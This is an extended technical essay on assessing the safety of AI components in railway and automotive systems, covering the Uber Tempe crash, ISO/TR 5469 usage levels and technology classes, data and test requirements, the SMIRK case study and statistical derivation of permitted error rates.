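ISO 21448 did not exist in 2018, but its terms fit the accident. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the lack of a goal for pedestrians outside a crossing was an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crossing. The operator's use of her phone was foreseeable misuse.

Uber had the information it needed to identify these hazards. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing the road outside pedestrian crossings. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this. In the eleven months before March 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video recordings of operators. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of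 each car from two operators to one to run more cars. It had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager without experience in that field.

NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the accident. Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to it. The pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests also contributed. NTSB attributes the operator's inattention partly to a well-documented effect of automation. People are poor at watching a machine for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer.

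This effect weakens the argument that an assistance system needs no SIL because a human can override it. The operator in Tempe could have taken control at any moment by steering or braking. An override reduces the risk only if the person notices the need for it in time, and a safety analyst has to demonstrate this, as with any other safeguard. Human control can also cause harm. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

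After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency even if this could only reduce the impact. Uber also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, returned to two operators and installed a camera system that detected when the driver looked away. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the collision. The result is plausible, but it covers only the scenario that the developers already knew.

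### The usage levels in TR 5469

The accident shows how much safety depends on an AI component's role in the wider system. TR 5469 classifies this role into six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions by the AI-based function possible |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
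| B1 | Used only during development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development, where the function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Not part of the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour |

The scheme combines the usage level with a technology class. To determine the class, the developers examine how the data are collected, how the model is derived from them and how it produces outputs in use. For each stage, they list the properties that safety requires, such as robustness to changes in the images. They then look for methods to achieve each property and for criteria to judge whether the result is acceptable. Existing standards cover all the required properties for Class I technology, additional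 methods fill the gaps for Class II, and Class III still lacks sufficient methods.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards can be used | An appropriate set of requirements is necessary | No known methods reduce the risk sufficiently | Not allowed for |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

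For Class II, developers must compile the "appropriate set of requirements" themselves, from established ways of reducing risk and from the chapters of TR 5469 on AI properties, testing, safeguards and development processes. The table has the same entry for every level from A1 to C, so it does not specify how much more evidence a system that brakes a train requires than a diagnostic display.

An assessor needs both the usage level and the SIL. The usage level describes how closely the AI is connected to the safety function, and the SIL reflects how much that function has to reduce the risk. For example, usage level A1 could apply to a machine guard at SIL 1 or to an obstacle detector at SIL 3.

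The table in TR 5469 has a stricter rule on learning than the rest of the document, which later recommends only that developers consider very carefully whether to use systems that change their own behaviour at levels A1 to C. The stricter rule is safer because a test result applies only to the function that the developers tested.

### Four components classified

The four cases below are classified using the definitions in TR 5469. Some of the classifications depend on details that a short product description would leave out.

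The obstacle detector of a driverless train belongs to A1, because its output leads to braking without a human decision. TR 5469 places the similar network in its warehouse vehicle example in Class II. Class II is much harder to justify on the open railway line, where the possible objects and weather vary far more, so the detector's network may belong to Class III. In either case, the developers have to fix the network's parameters before use.

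A model that analyses brake sensor data inside the safety-related system and informs maintenance staff about wear is a diagnostic aid at level A2. If it can stop the train by itself, it makes automated decisions and is at level A1. TR 5469 also notes that the evaluation depends on how important the diagnosis is for safety. Errors in the diagnosis can lower the SIL that the brakes achieve, even if the model never operates them. Suppose dangerous faults in the brake electronics occur at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and engineers assume in the safety calculation that the diagnosis reveals 90% of them in time. The remaining rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the limit for SIL 3. If the model reveals only 60%, the remaining rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets only the limit for SIL 2.

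A language model that writes code for a brake controller is a development tool. Because the finished code decides when to brake, B1 fits best. B2 would fit if the code only displayed information and a person made every decision. The model has far too many parameters for anyone to verify, which suggests Class III. However, engineers can review the code it produces, test it and trace it to requirements with the methods of IEC 61508-3. If an assessor accepts these checks as the additional methods, Class II is defensible.

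Those checks have to be independent of the language model. Suppose it misreads a speed in kilometres per hour as metres per second and writes both the program and its tests on that basis. The tests would pass, and every train would contain the same systematic error. Mistakes made by an AI component can therefore reach operation even if the component is used only during development.

Running an AI component and a safety system on separate computers is not sufficient for level D, because the AI component can still change how often the safety system has to act. For example, an optimiser may calculate energy-saving speeds for a train while a separate train protection system applies the brakes if the train goes too fast. If the optimiser often runs the train close to the speed limit, the protection system has to intervene more often. TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes the demand rate on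 a safety system as an example of level C. Suppose the protection system fails in one of 100 demands. With one demand a year, it fails once in 100 years on average, but with ten demands a year, the same system fails once in ten years.

The optimiser qualifies for D if it cannot delay or alter the protection's signals and the developers also limit the speeds it can choose, so that it places no additional demands on the protection. It may then even learn during use. The safety argument then depends entirely on showing that the two systems are separate, including where they share power supplies, memory and communication links.

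### Components with no assigned integrity level

Developers have a strong incentive to show that an AI component needs no SIL, because most of the requirements then don't apply to it. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that such a component can still cause harm. They work for the chip manufacturer Qualcomm and discuss cars, for which ISO 26262 has its own levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. A component below ASIL A is graded QM (quality management), which means that the developer's normal quality procedures are considered sufficient.

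Engineers determine the ASIL from three ratings: the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), the exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and how hard the hazard is for people to control (C1 to C3). In the standard's table, the ASIL depends only on the sum of these three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything below 7 is QM. If a hazard cannot injure anyone, or if people can generally control it, it is rated S0 or C0 respectively and needs no ASIL.

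Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A model helps to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. On an ordinary road next to a motorway, the model wrongly determines that the car is on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and collides with another vehicle. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the grade is QM, even though S2 means severe and possibly life-threatening injuries.

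An analysis under ISO 21448 leads to a different next step for the same event. The first decision is based on severity and controllability, not exposure. Because both are above zero, the developers have to assess the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. One possible criterion is that the risk must be no greater than with a competent human driver. The paper's example of a numerical target is at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. For 100,000 cars that each travel 15,000 kilometres a year, this would still permit 1,500 events annually, so the target means little until the developers define which events count.

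The example shows that a QM grade does not rule out serious harm, but it includes no measurement of how often that harm occurs. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for discussion, that the remaining risk exceeds the criterion. The requirements they derive are also only illustrative and are not very consistent with each other. One requires the model to be right in at least 99% of cases, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires at least five evaluations per second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each evaluation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time.

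In this example, raising the exposure or controllability class by one step would raise the sum to 7 and the grade from QM to ASIL A. The analysis sets no safety goal because it holds the driver responsible for activating the function only on suitable roads. But the driver may not know exactly which roads are suitable and may rely on whether the car offers the function. A more cautious analyst could therefore choose C3 and obtain ASIL A without using ISO 21448. Part of the disagreement is about how realistically engineers rate human control, as in Tempe.

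The classification in TR 5469 supports the central claim. Even if an assessor accepts the QM grade and treats the road-recognition model as outside any safety function, the model can still create situations in which the driver or the emergency braking has to prevent a collision, so it belongs to level C. Level D would be wrong because the model can affect safety without interfering electronically with the brakes. A Class II model at level C requires additional safety measures and must not learn during use.

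Abbaspour and colleagues go further and demand a full SOTIF assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its grade. One example does not justify such a broad rule. A model that counts passengers to adjust the ventilation is also a perception component, but a wrong count may only make the air stuffy. If the hazard analysis shows that the model cannot injure anyone and is separate from all safety functions, level D applies and a full assessment would add nothing. The developers should have to record this reasoning, because "QM" alone does not show whether they considered errors the model can make without malfunctioning.

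## Examining the training data and the model

If an AI component can affect a safety function, the assessor has to examine how the component was developed as well as its role in the system. The examination follows the three stages that TR 5469 uses to determine the technology class: data acquisition, knowledge induction (training) and processing, in which the finished model produces outputs.

The developers break each required property down into concrete topics and derive the acceptance criteria from the methods they choose for each topic. For the train's obstacle detector, part of the result could look like this:

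| Stage | Property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The images cover the conditions of use | Count the images for each combination of weather, light and obstacle | No dangerous combination from the hazard analysis is empty |
| Knowledge induction | The model works beyond its training examples | Compare errors on training and validation images | The difference stays below a limit set in advance |
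| Processing | Small changes to an image do not change the output | Vary brightness, noise and camera angle | The detector still finds the obstacle in a stated share of cases |

The developers also have to show that a component meeting all the criteria leaves only a tolerable risk. This is hard because TR 5469 mostly lists quantities to measure and leaves the limits to the developers. An assessor should therefore ask where each limit comes from. For example, a limit on late detections supports the safety argument if it follows from the braking distance, but not if the developers chose it after seeing the model's results.

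### Data requirements

The operational design domain determines what the data must contain. If the train runs in winter, the developers need images of snow. If it never runs at night, night images are irrelevant. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe four properties that data requirements should address, with an example of each:

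- Relevance: the data match the conditions of use. Developers should collect images with the same camera model that the product uses.
- Accuracy: the data agree with reality. At least three experts should check each image for a skin cancer detector and label doubtful cases as cancerous.
- Balance: the data have a suitable distribution. A model that forecasts the weather all year needs about the same number of samples from every month.
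- Completeness: the data cover the whole operational design domain. A security camera that works around the clock needs images from day and night.

Labelling doubtful cases as cancerous makes the model more cautious. But if the developers label the test data the same way, they cannot measure how many healthy patients the model sends for treatment.

Balance can conflict with representativeness. Suppose developers test a detector on 500 obstacles in front of a low sun and 500 in other light. It misses 50 in front of the sun and one in other light, or 5.1% of the whole test set. If only 1% of real obstacles appear in front of a low sun, the expected miss rate in use is

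0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%.

The balanced test set is useful because it reveals the weakness, whereas a random sample might contain only a few examples of it. The assessor needs to know the result for each condition and how often that condition occurs in use.

Simulated images have to meet the same requirements. According to Imrie and colleagues, a simulator must reproduce real behaviour, cover the operating environment and produce inputs like those the finished system will receive. TR 5469 also calls for evidence that simulator results correspond to real-world results.

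### Rare cases, labels and test data

TR 5469 links the test data to the hazard analysis with four questions:

- Do the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that lead to each risk?
- Are the data for each of these situations large and diverse enough?
- Does the model give stable results for inputs that a person would consider equivalent?

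A fallen tree may appear in four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five ranges of distance and four seasons, which makes 240 combinations. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, where every pair of values, such as snow and dusk, occurs in at least one test. This takes at least 20 tests here, because there are 5 × 4 pairs of distance and weather. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only with snow, dusk and a distance of over 800 metres. TR 5469 therefore suggests stricter coverage where the risk justifies it, such as all combinations of three values, which would take at least 80 tests here.

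Ordinary data collection seldom yields the most dangerous cases. A train with a camera can travel the same line for years without recording an overturned lorry. Developers can stage or simulate such scenes, but a detector trained only on simulated lorries may have learned features of the simulator. The test data should therefore include real images of at least some rare cases.

TR 5469 lists wrong labels among the main causes of errors in training. In its example of a labelling policy, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third person repeats the work for a random 10%. Suppose developers use the same policy to label images containing 100,000 obstacles, and each person overlooks 5% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the first two people both overlook 0.25%, or 250 obstacles. About 25 of these are in the third person's sample, and that person finds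 about 24, so the developers can estimate the total that the first two missed. In practice, all three may overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. These pedestrians may also be the hardest for the model to detect.

The test data must be independent of the training data. A camera that takes ten images per second produces many nearly identical pictures. If the developers split these images at random, almost every test image has a near-duplicate in the training data, and the detector can pass by recognising the scene. They should instead assign whole journeys, or preferably whole lines, to one set or the other. Repeated use also weakens a test set. If the developers try 50 versions of the model and keep the one with the best test result, that result is partly due to luck. The assessor should therefore ask who had access to the final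 test data and how often the developers used them.

### Choices made during training

The developers have to justify the type of model, the formula that scores its errors, when they stop training and how they treat outliers. TR 5469 recommends trying models of different sizes and using a smaller one if it still meets the other objectives, because large models can be too sensitive to their inputs. This is a reasonable starting point, but a model that is too small cannot make fine distinctions, such as between a fallen branch and its shadow.

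The stopping rule determines how long the program keeps adjusting the parameters. Suppose a detector misses 4% of the obstacles in the training images and 5% in the validation images after ten passes through the training data. After 50 passes, it misses 0.5% and 7% respectively. It has begun to memorise the training images, so the developers should stop much earlier. They should also write down the rule before training. TR 5469 notes that the end of training is only a precondition for testing and does not guarantee the quality of the model.

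Braband and Schäbe accept either of two outcomes: the model classifies all training data correctly, or the developers can calculate its error probability well. They argue that one misclassified example near the boundary between two classes can represent many similar inputs that the model would also misclassify. For images, however, a perfect result on the training data is a doubtful goal, because a model that has memorised every wrong label also achieves it. Developers of image models therefore have to rely on the error probability, which they have to estimate from separate data.

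To check how the developers handled outliers, the assessor can ask for a list of all the images they removed, with the reason for each. It also helps to train the model with and without a questionable group of images. If ten images of overturned lorries change how the model detects ordinary cars, the model depends too heavily on them.

Training usually starts from random parameter values and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Braband and Schäbe therefore treat the parameters as random values with some spread. If five runs give miss rates between 1.0% and 1.2%, the data determine the model's behaviour fairly well, whereas miss rates between 1% and 4% would suggest that they do not.

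### The universal approximation theorem

Developers sometimes support the choice of a neural network with a mathematical result, the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko proved in 1989. It concerns the simple network F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with N terms in the sum and a continuous S-shaped curve φ. Let f be the true function, and let f be continuous on a closed and bounded range of inputs. Then for every permitted deviation ε > 0, there are a number N and parameters vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

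|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in that range.

With a single input, for example, a large wᵢ turns the S-shaped curve into almost a step. Ten such steps, each 0.1 high, form a staircase that follows any continuous curve rising from 0 to 1 with an error of about 0.05 at most. A hundred steps reduce the error to 0.005. Downward steps can follow a falling curve.

The theorem removes one objection to neural networks, because a large enough network can follow Anscombe's arch, which no straight line can. Braband and Schäbe call it quite a strong result for this reason. However, the theorem only states that suitable parameters exist. It does not give the number of terms needed for a particular task or show that training finds the parameters.

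The theorem also concerns the true function at every input, but the developers know its values only at their examples. The theorem applies equally to a network that follows the arch through Anscombe's eleven points and to one that passes through the same points but swings up to 100 between them. Braband and Schäbe suggest enlarging a network with a single layer of terms until its result converges, which would show that additional terms no longer matter. But if the data contain no examples with snow, the result can converge to a function that is wrong in snow.

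Finally, the true function must be continuous, but a yes-or-no decision is not. Suppose a branch counts as an obstacle (1) if its diameter is at least 10 centimetres and as harmless (0) otherwise. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1, so near 10 centimetres it is off by about 0.5 for some branches, however many terms it has. Braband and Schäbe therefore want the developers to justify the assumption that a continuous function can separate the classes. For a detector, a safe solution is to train the model to report even branches well below the dangerous size.

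### Small changes to the input

A trained model can change its output because of a change that no person would notice. A simple model shows why. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +0.01 or −0.01, and reports an obstacle if the sum is above zero. Someone now changes every pixel by 1% of its range, always in the direction that lowers the sum. The sum falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

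Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only 0.01. An obstacle with a score of 0.5 is therefore still detected under random noise but missed under the deliberate change, so good results with random noise are weak evidence about performance in the worst case.

Engineers call inputs with such deliberate changes adversarial examples. According to TR 5469, these inputs often work against several models with different structures, and attackers can also create them in the physical world by putting stickers on objects. Defences such as training with adversarial examples or filtering the input help in some cases, but attackers have overcome several of these defences.

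Whether the assessor should require such a defence depends on who could attack the system and whom an attack would harm. TR 5469 allows protection to be omitted in some cases if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This exception does not apply to a railway line beside a public footpath. In every case, the system needs to be robust to ordinary changes, such as rain on the lens, vibration or an ageing sensor. Testers can check this by applying these changes to images with known answers. They can also look for an image's safe radius, the largest amount of change that can never alter the output.

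### Explanation methods and formal proof

An explanation method indicates which parts of an input influenced the output. One such method, randomised input sampling, covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the model's output each time. If the detector misses the obstacle whenever a certain area is covered, that area appears bright on a heat map. If the bright area is the gravel beside the track rather than the fallen tree, the developers may discover that all their training images of trees came from one stretch of line with unusual gravel. Testing the model on images from the same stretch would not have revealed this.

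Heat maps are useful for finding mistakes and investigating accidents, but they cannot show that a model is safe. TR 5469 warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Even if engineers understand what happens in the middle layers of a network, the calculations in the other layers can invalidate their explanation. A bright area on the tree shows only that the model used the tree in this image, and the model may use the gravel in the next one.

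Formal verification provides a proof for all inputs in a defined range. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, two internal values and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 0.1), y = a − b.

The engineers want to prove that y is never negative. A simple tool calculates that a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.9, so y must lie between −0.9 and 1. This range includes negative values because the tool treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x. If the tool divides the input range into ten pieces of width 0.1, the lower limit for y is 0 in each piece, which completes the proof. With 100 inputs, dividing each range into ten pieces would produce 10¹⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools track how the internal values depend on each other and divide the range only where necessary, but large models remain a problem.

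*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares current verification tools. The competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The competition uses standard file formats for networks and the properties to be proved, so an assessor can more easily repeat a proof with another team's tool. The results help an assessor choose a tool, but they are not evidence about networks outside the benchmarks.

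The bigger limitation is that a proof covers only inputs that engineers can describe with a formula. Nobody can write a formula for every image of a fallen tree, so engineers instead prove that the detector still finds the tree in a particular image when no pixel changes by more than 1%. A thousand such proofs cover only a thousand test images and slight variations of them. For a small network with a few measured inputs, such as speed and distance, a proof can cover the whole operating range and may replace much of the testing.

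### The software and hardware that run the model

The product often runs a converted version of the model. The conversion may save memory and time by rounding parameters to 256 possible values, but this rounding can move a weak detection below the threshold. The developers should run both versions on the same images and investigate every difference. Tests and proofs for the original model apply to the converted version only to the extent that this comparison shows the two behave alike.

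Hardware faults can also change a parameter. If a computer stores the value 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number, a fault in the lowest bit changes it by 0.00000006. A fault in the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. TR 5469 cites research that found deep neural networks to be rather insensitive to such temporary faults, and recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately change individual parameters to find the vulnerable parts of the network. Designers can then protect the memory that stores those parts. The test is still needed despite the general finding, because a fault in a single parameter can be enough to disable a detector.

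### The SMIRK example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues publish the requirements, data and results for a complete AI component. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that stops a car for pedestrians on country roads. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers forbid its use in a real vehicle. Its detector is old and small by today's standards, but the example still shows how an assessor can work through such evidence.

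In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data by compressing the relevant part of the image and reconstructing it. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unknown and does not brake. This prevents unnecessary emergency braking, which can also be fatal.

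The operational design domain is very narrow: a single-lane road between green fields, clear daylight, no other traffic, a speed of at most 70 km/h and no more than one pedestrian. From this, the developers derived 20 data requirements. For example, the data must

- show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds up to 15 km/h,
- include all types of pedestrians in the domain, some of them partly hidden, and
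- mark each pedestrian with a box no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the developers recorded each in 616 movements, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. They added 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. No figure appears in more than one data set. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The final test data contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the test. The data sets are thus well separated, but only the three together meet the requirement to include all types of pedestrians, since the training data contain no child.

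The final test used 208,884 images and gave the following results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

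The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved this problem but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The complete component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. This is within the limit in the test report but exceeds the 1% that the written requirement allows, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all requirements.

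Some limits also have a weak basis. The 93% limit comes from an example in a general guide, though the developers checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. The percentages for missed pedestrians include images without pedestrians in the denominator. Excluding those images raises the miss rate within 50 metres from 3.2% to 3.4%, still well below the limit.

The average hides a more serious problem with construction workers. Borg and colleagues look closely at children, whom they consider the most difficult group, and find that SMIRK meets the limits for them. But the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses that the anomaly detector causes, all of them within 50 metres. Each of the three figures appears in about 29,000 images at this distance, so the component misses the construction worker in almost 9% of them, which exceeds the limit of 7%. Construction workers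 are also among the people most likely to stand on a country road. A likely reason for the misses is that the anomaly detector was trained only on people in ordinary clothes and treats work clothes as unknown.

The effect in traffic could be greater than 9%, because SMIRK continues to ignore an object after rejecting it once. In the simulated driving tests, it nevertheless braked immediately in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. Borg and colleagues state that these 25 scenarios cover all pairs of the chosen conditions, but the six figures and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs. The construction worker, for example, appears in four scenarios but never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

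An assessor can find these flaws only because the developers published their requirements and detailed results, not just a statement that all requirements were met. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of performance on real roads, because almost nothing in the simulated scenes varies except the clouds and the objects the developers added.

### Pretrained models with undisclosed data

SMIRK's developers trained their detector from random starting values, so they know every image that influenced it. Many developers instead take a large model that another company has pretrained on a huge dataset and adapt it with a few thousand images of their own. Such a model may perform better on unfamiliar scenes because its training data was far more varied. But if the supplier does not disclose the original data, the assessor can inspect only the images used for the adaptation.

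If the supplier hands over the model's parameters, the developers can freeze them, inject faults, attempt formal proofs and test exactly the version that the product will run. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it at any time, and most of these checks are impossible. The developers can still produce heat maps by randomised input sampling, which requires only inputs and outputs, but a remote model does not meet Braband and Schäbe's demand for disclosure.

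New test data can partly replace the missing inspection of the training data. Public test images are unsuitable because the training data may have included them, so the testers should record new images after the supplier has finished training and keep them secret. If these images represent the operational design domain, the testers can use them to estimate the error rate without knowing the training data. Inspecting the training data would not have provided this estimate, because even a good data set does not guarantee a good model.

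The inspection also shows where to look for errors. An assessor who finds no images of snow in the training data will ask for more tests in snow. Without access to the data, the assessor has to derive all tests from the hazard analysis and the operational design domain, and may never think of the condition that the model has not learned. An independent body could reduce this gap by examining the data under a confidentiality agreement and answering the assessor's questions, such as how many images show fallen trees at dusk. A supplier's general description of its data is a much weaker substitute because nobody else can check it.

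Testing is also a poor way to find deliberate manipulation. Suppose someone altered the original data so that the model ignores any object with a certain yellow symbol. If one in ten million obstacles carries this symbol by chance, a test with 100,000 obstacles has only about a 1% chance of including one, but an attacker can attach the symbol whenever he likes. Records of where the data came from and who could change it would make such an attack less likely, but only the supplier has these records.

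For these reasons, a pretrained model with undisclosed data is difficult to place in Class II of TR 5469. An assessor might accept it for a function with a low SIL if the conditions of use are narrow and the new test data cover them well. For an obstacle detector at SIL 3 on an open line, the available evidence leaves too much unexplained. For models that are hard to test, TR 5469 also mentions changing the design so that the safety function no longer depends on the model. The model would then belong to usage level C. It could, for example, slow the train earlier than necessary, provided that a conventional system can stop the train in time without it.

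## Deriving the model's permitted error rate from the system's safety target

An assessor can inspect the data and the model to see where errors are likely. To judge whether the errors are rare enough, the assessor also needs a limit on the error rate, which has to be derived from the safety target of the whole system.

Engineers divide the total permitted rate or probability of dangerous failure, called the failure budget, among the parts of the system. Braband and Schäbe set aside a share for a trained model, which leaves less for the hardware.

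For the obstacle detector of the freight train, the budget is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 3). To turn this rate into a permitted share of missed obstacles, engineers need to know how often a train meets an obstacle. Suppose it happens once in 10,000 hours. The system may then miss

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.001

of the obstacles. If the model gets half of the budget, it may miss one obstacle in 2,000. On a line where obstacles are ten times as frequent, the same SIL permits only one miss in 20,000. A developer who underestimates the number of obstacles therefore gets too generous a limit, and the assessor should check this estimate as carefully as the model.

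No rule determines how large the model's share should be. Giving it 90% of the failure budget would make the model's target easier to meet, but would leave only 10% for the hardware, which might then need a second camera or computer.

### A classifier with a single input

Braband and Schäbe work through the calculation for an artificial system that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measured value. For example, suppose a sensor monitors the danger zone of a machine. Its reading is usually low if a person is in the zone (left) and high if the zone is empty (right). The machine runs if the reading is above a threshold z and stops otherwise. The dangerous error is a reading above z while a person is in the zone.

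The readings in each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which is fully described by its mean m and its spread σ (the standard deviation). The probabilities of the two errors are

α = 1 − Φ((z − mₗ)/σₗ) for a missed person, and

β = Φ((z − mᵣ)/σᵣ) for an unnecessary stop,

where the indices l and r stand for left and right. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and spread 1 is at most x. A higher threshold makes missed people rarer and unnecessary stops more frequent.

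SIL 1 permits a probability of dangerous failure of 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the model. If the developers knew the mean and the spread exactly, they could use the model's whole share for α. In practice they estimate both from a sample, and the estimates may be wrong, so Braband and Schäbe divide the share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

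γ is the probability that a parameter is worse than the bound the developers calculate for it. It counts twice because α depends on two parameters. Adding the three probabilities means assuming that the classifier always fails if either bound is wrong. This is too pessimistic, so the true failure probability is lower than the sum.

Suppose the developers take 100 readings with people in the zone and obtain a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If these values were exact, a threshold of 1.96 would be enough, because 2.5% of normally distributed readings lie above it. But the true mean may be higher than 0 and the true spread larger than 1, and either would push more readings over the threshold. The developers therefore replace the estimates with their upper bounds:

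mean: 0 + 2.276 × 1/√100 = 0.228

spread: 1 × √(99/70.2) = 1.188

The number 2.276 comes from the t distribution and 70.2 from the chi-squared distribution, the standard distributions for the errors of an estimated mean and an estimated spread. The threshold becomes

z = 0.228 + 1.96 × 1.188 = 2.56.

For the empty zone, the developers adjust the mean downward instead of upward, because low readings cause the unnecessary stops. If 100 readings of the empty zone have a mean of 5 and a spread of 1, the developers use a lower bound of 4.77 for the mean and an upper bound of 1.19 for the spread. With a threshold of 2.56, the machine then stops unnecessarily in up to 3.1% of cases. With the unadjusted estimates and a threshold of 1.96, the figure would have been 0.1%. The operator therefore loses some production time because of the small sample, but the people at the machine remain protected.

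Braband and Schäbe describe these directions correctly in their text, but their printed formulas reverse the signs, subtracting the margin from the left mean and adding it to the right one. A developer who followed the formulas would get a threshold of 2.10. With that threshold, the classifier would miss 5.7% of people if the true mean and spread were at their upper bounds, more than twice the permitted 2.5%.

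The developers also choose how to divide the budget between α and γ. Setting α = 0.04 and γ = 0.005 stays within the budget of 0.05, but lowers the threshold from 2.56 to 2.40, and the machine makes fewer unnecessary stops. The developers should choose the division before they see the readings, because otherwise they could pick whichever gives the more convenient result.

In the usual statistical interpretation, γ describes how often the method fails over repeated samples. If 80 teams each took their own sample, about one of them would calculate a bound for the mean that is too low. Braband and Schäbe point out that treating γ as the probability that the true value lies outside a particular bound requires a Bayesian interpretation, which starts from an assumed distribution of the unknown parameter and updates it with the data.

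The difference matters to a factory that buys 1,000 of these machines. Errors counted in α are scattered over many demands, but an unlucky sample gives all 1,000 machines the same low threshold, which exposes everyone who enters a danger zone to the mistake. Since α + 2γ averages over lucky and unlucky samples, an assessor could reasonably demand a smaller γ than the budget requires.

### The same calculation for SIL 4

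Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation for SIL 4 to the reader. The same proportions and 100 readings give the following results.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole function | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Share of the model, α + 2γ | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
| γ | 0.0125 | 0.0000125 |
| Threshold if mean and spread were known | 1.96 | 4.06 |
| Upper bound for the mean | 0.23 | 0.44 |
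| Upper bound for the spread | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| Threshold based on 100 readings | 2.56 | 6.1 |

A threshold of 6.1 is usable only if the two classes are very far apart. For unnecessary stops to be as rare as missed people, the two measured means would have to differ by about 12 spreads, compared with about 5 for SIL 1.

The assumption of a normal distribution is a more serious problem. The highest of 100 normally distributed readings typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The SIL 1 threshold is therefore at the edge of the data, where the readings might reveal a badly chosen distribution. The SIL 4 threshold is far beyond the data, so the estimate of how many readings exceed it depends entirely on the assumed distribution.

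Suppose one person in 1,000 wears reflective clothing that raises the reading to about 8. A sample of 100 people has a 90% chance of including nobody in such clothing, so the developers would probably not discover the problem. The classifier misses almost everyone who wears it, or nearly one person in 1,000. At SIL 1, this is small compared with the permitted error rate of 25 in 1,000. At SIL 4, it is almost ten times the limit for the entire function, including the hardware.

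A much less conspicuous deviation is enough to break the SIL 4 limit. The t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but more of its values lie far from the centre. If the readings followed it, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, about 1.1% would exceed the SIL 1 threshold of 2.56, which is within the permitted 2.5%. But about 0.026% would exceed the SIL 4 threshold of 6.1, about ten times the permitted 0.0025%.

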